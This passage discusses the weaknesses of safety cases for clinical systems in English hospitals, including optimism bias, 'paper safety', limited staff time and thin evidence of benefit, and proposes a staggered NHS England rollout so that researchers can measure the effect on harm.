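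Their reply describes well how to write a safety case, but it does not remove the incentive to be optimistic. Some researchers have suggested also writing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A hospital could instead give an independent reviewer the time to look for missing hazards and the authority to delay the launch.

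Another common criticism is that safety cases become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that a team completes to get approval and then forgets. Feakins and colleagues argue that teams should start the case early and keep revising it until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not just because test planes did not crash. But many English hospitals lack the staff time for this. A safety officer with less than three days a year for each product could probably write a case but not keep it current.

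There is also little proof that safety cases reduce harm. Industries that have long used them, such as nuclear power, also have strict inspections and extensive training, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contribute. Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents and did not measure injuries. Writing a case can still be useful if it makes people check their assumptions. In the heart-failure example, it might lead the clinic to question the assumption that nurses catch 90% of errors.

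England's revision of its standards could provide better evidence. If NHS England introduced the new requirements at different hospitals in random order, researchers could compare rates of harm before and after each hospital adopted them. They would have to measure harm from patients' records rather than incident reports, because a hospital that takes safety cases seriously may also report more of its mistakes.
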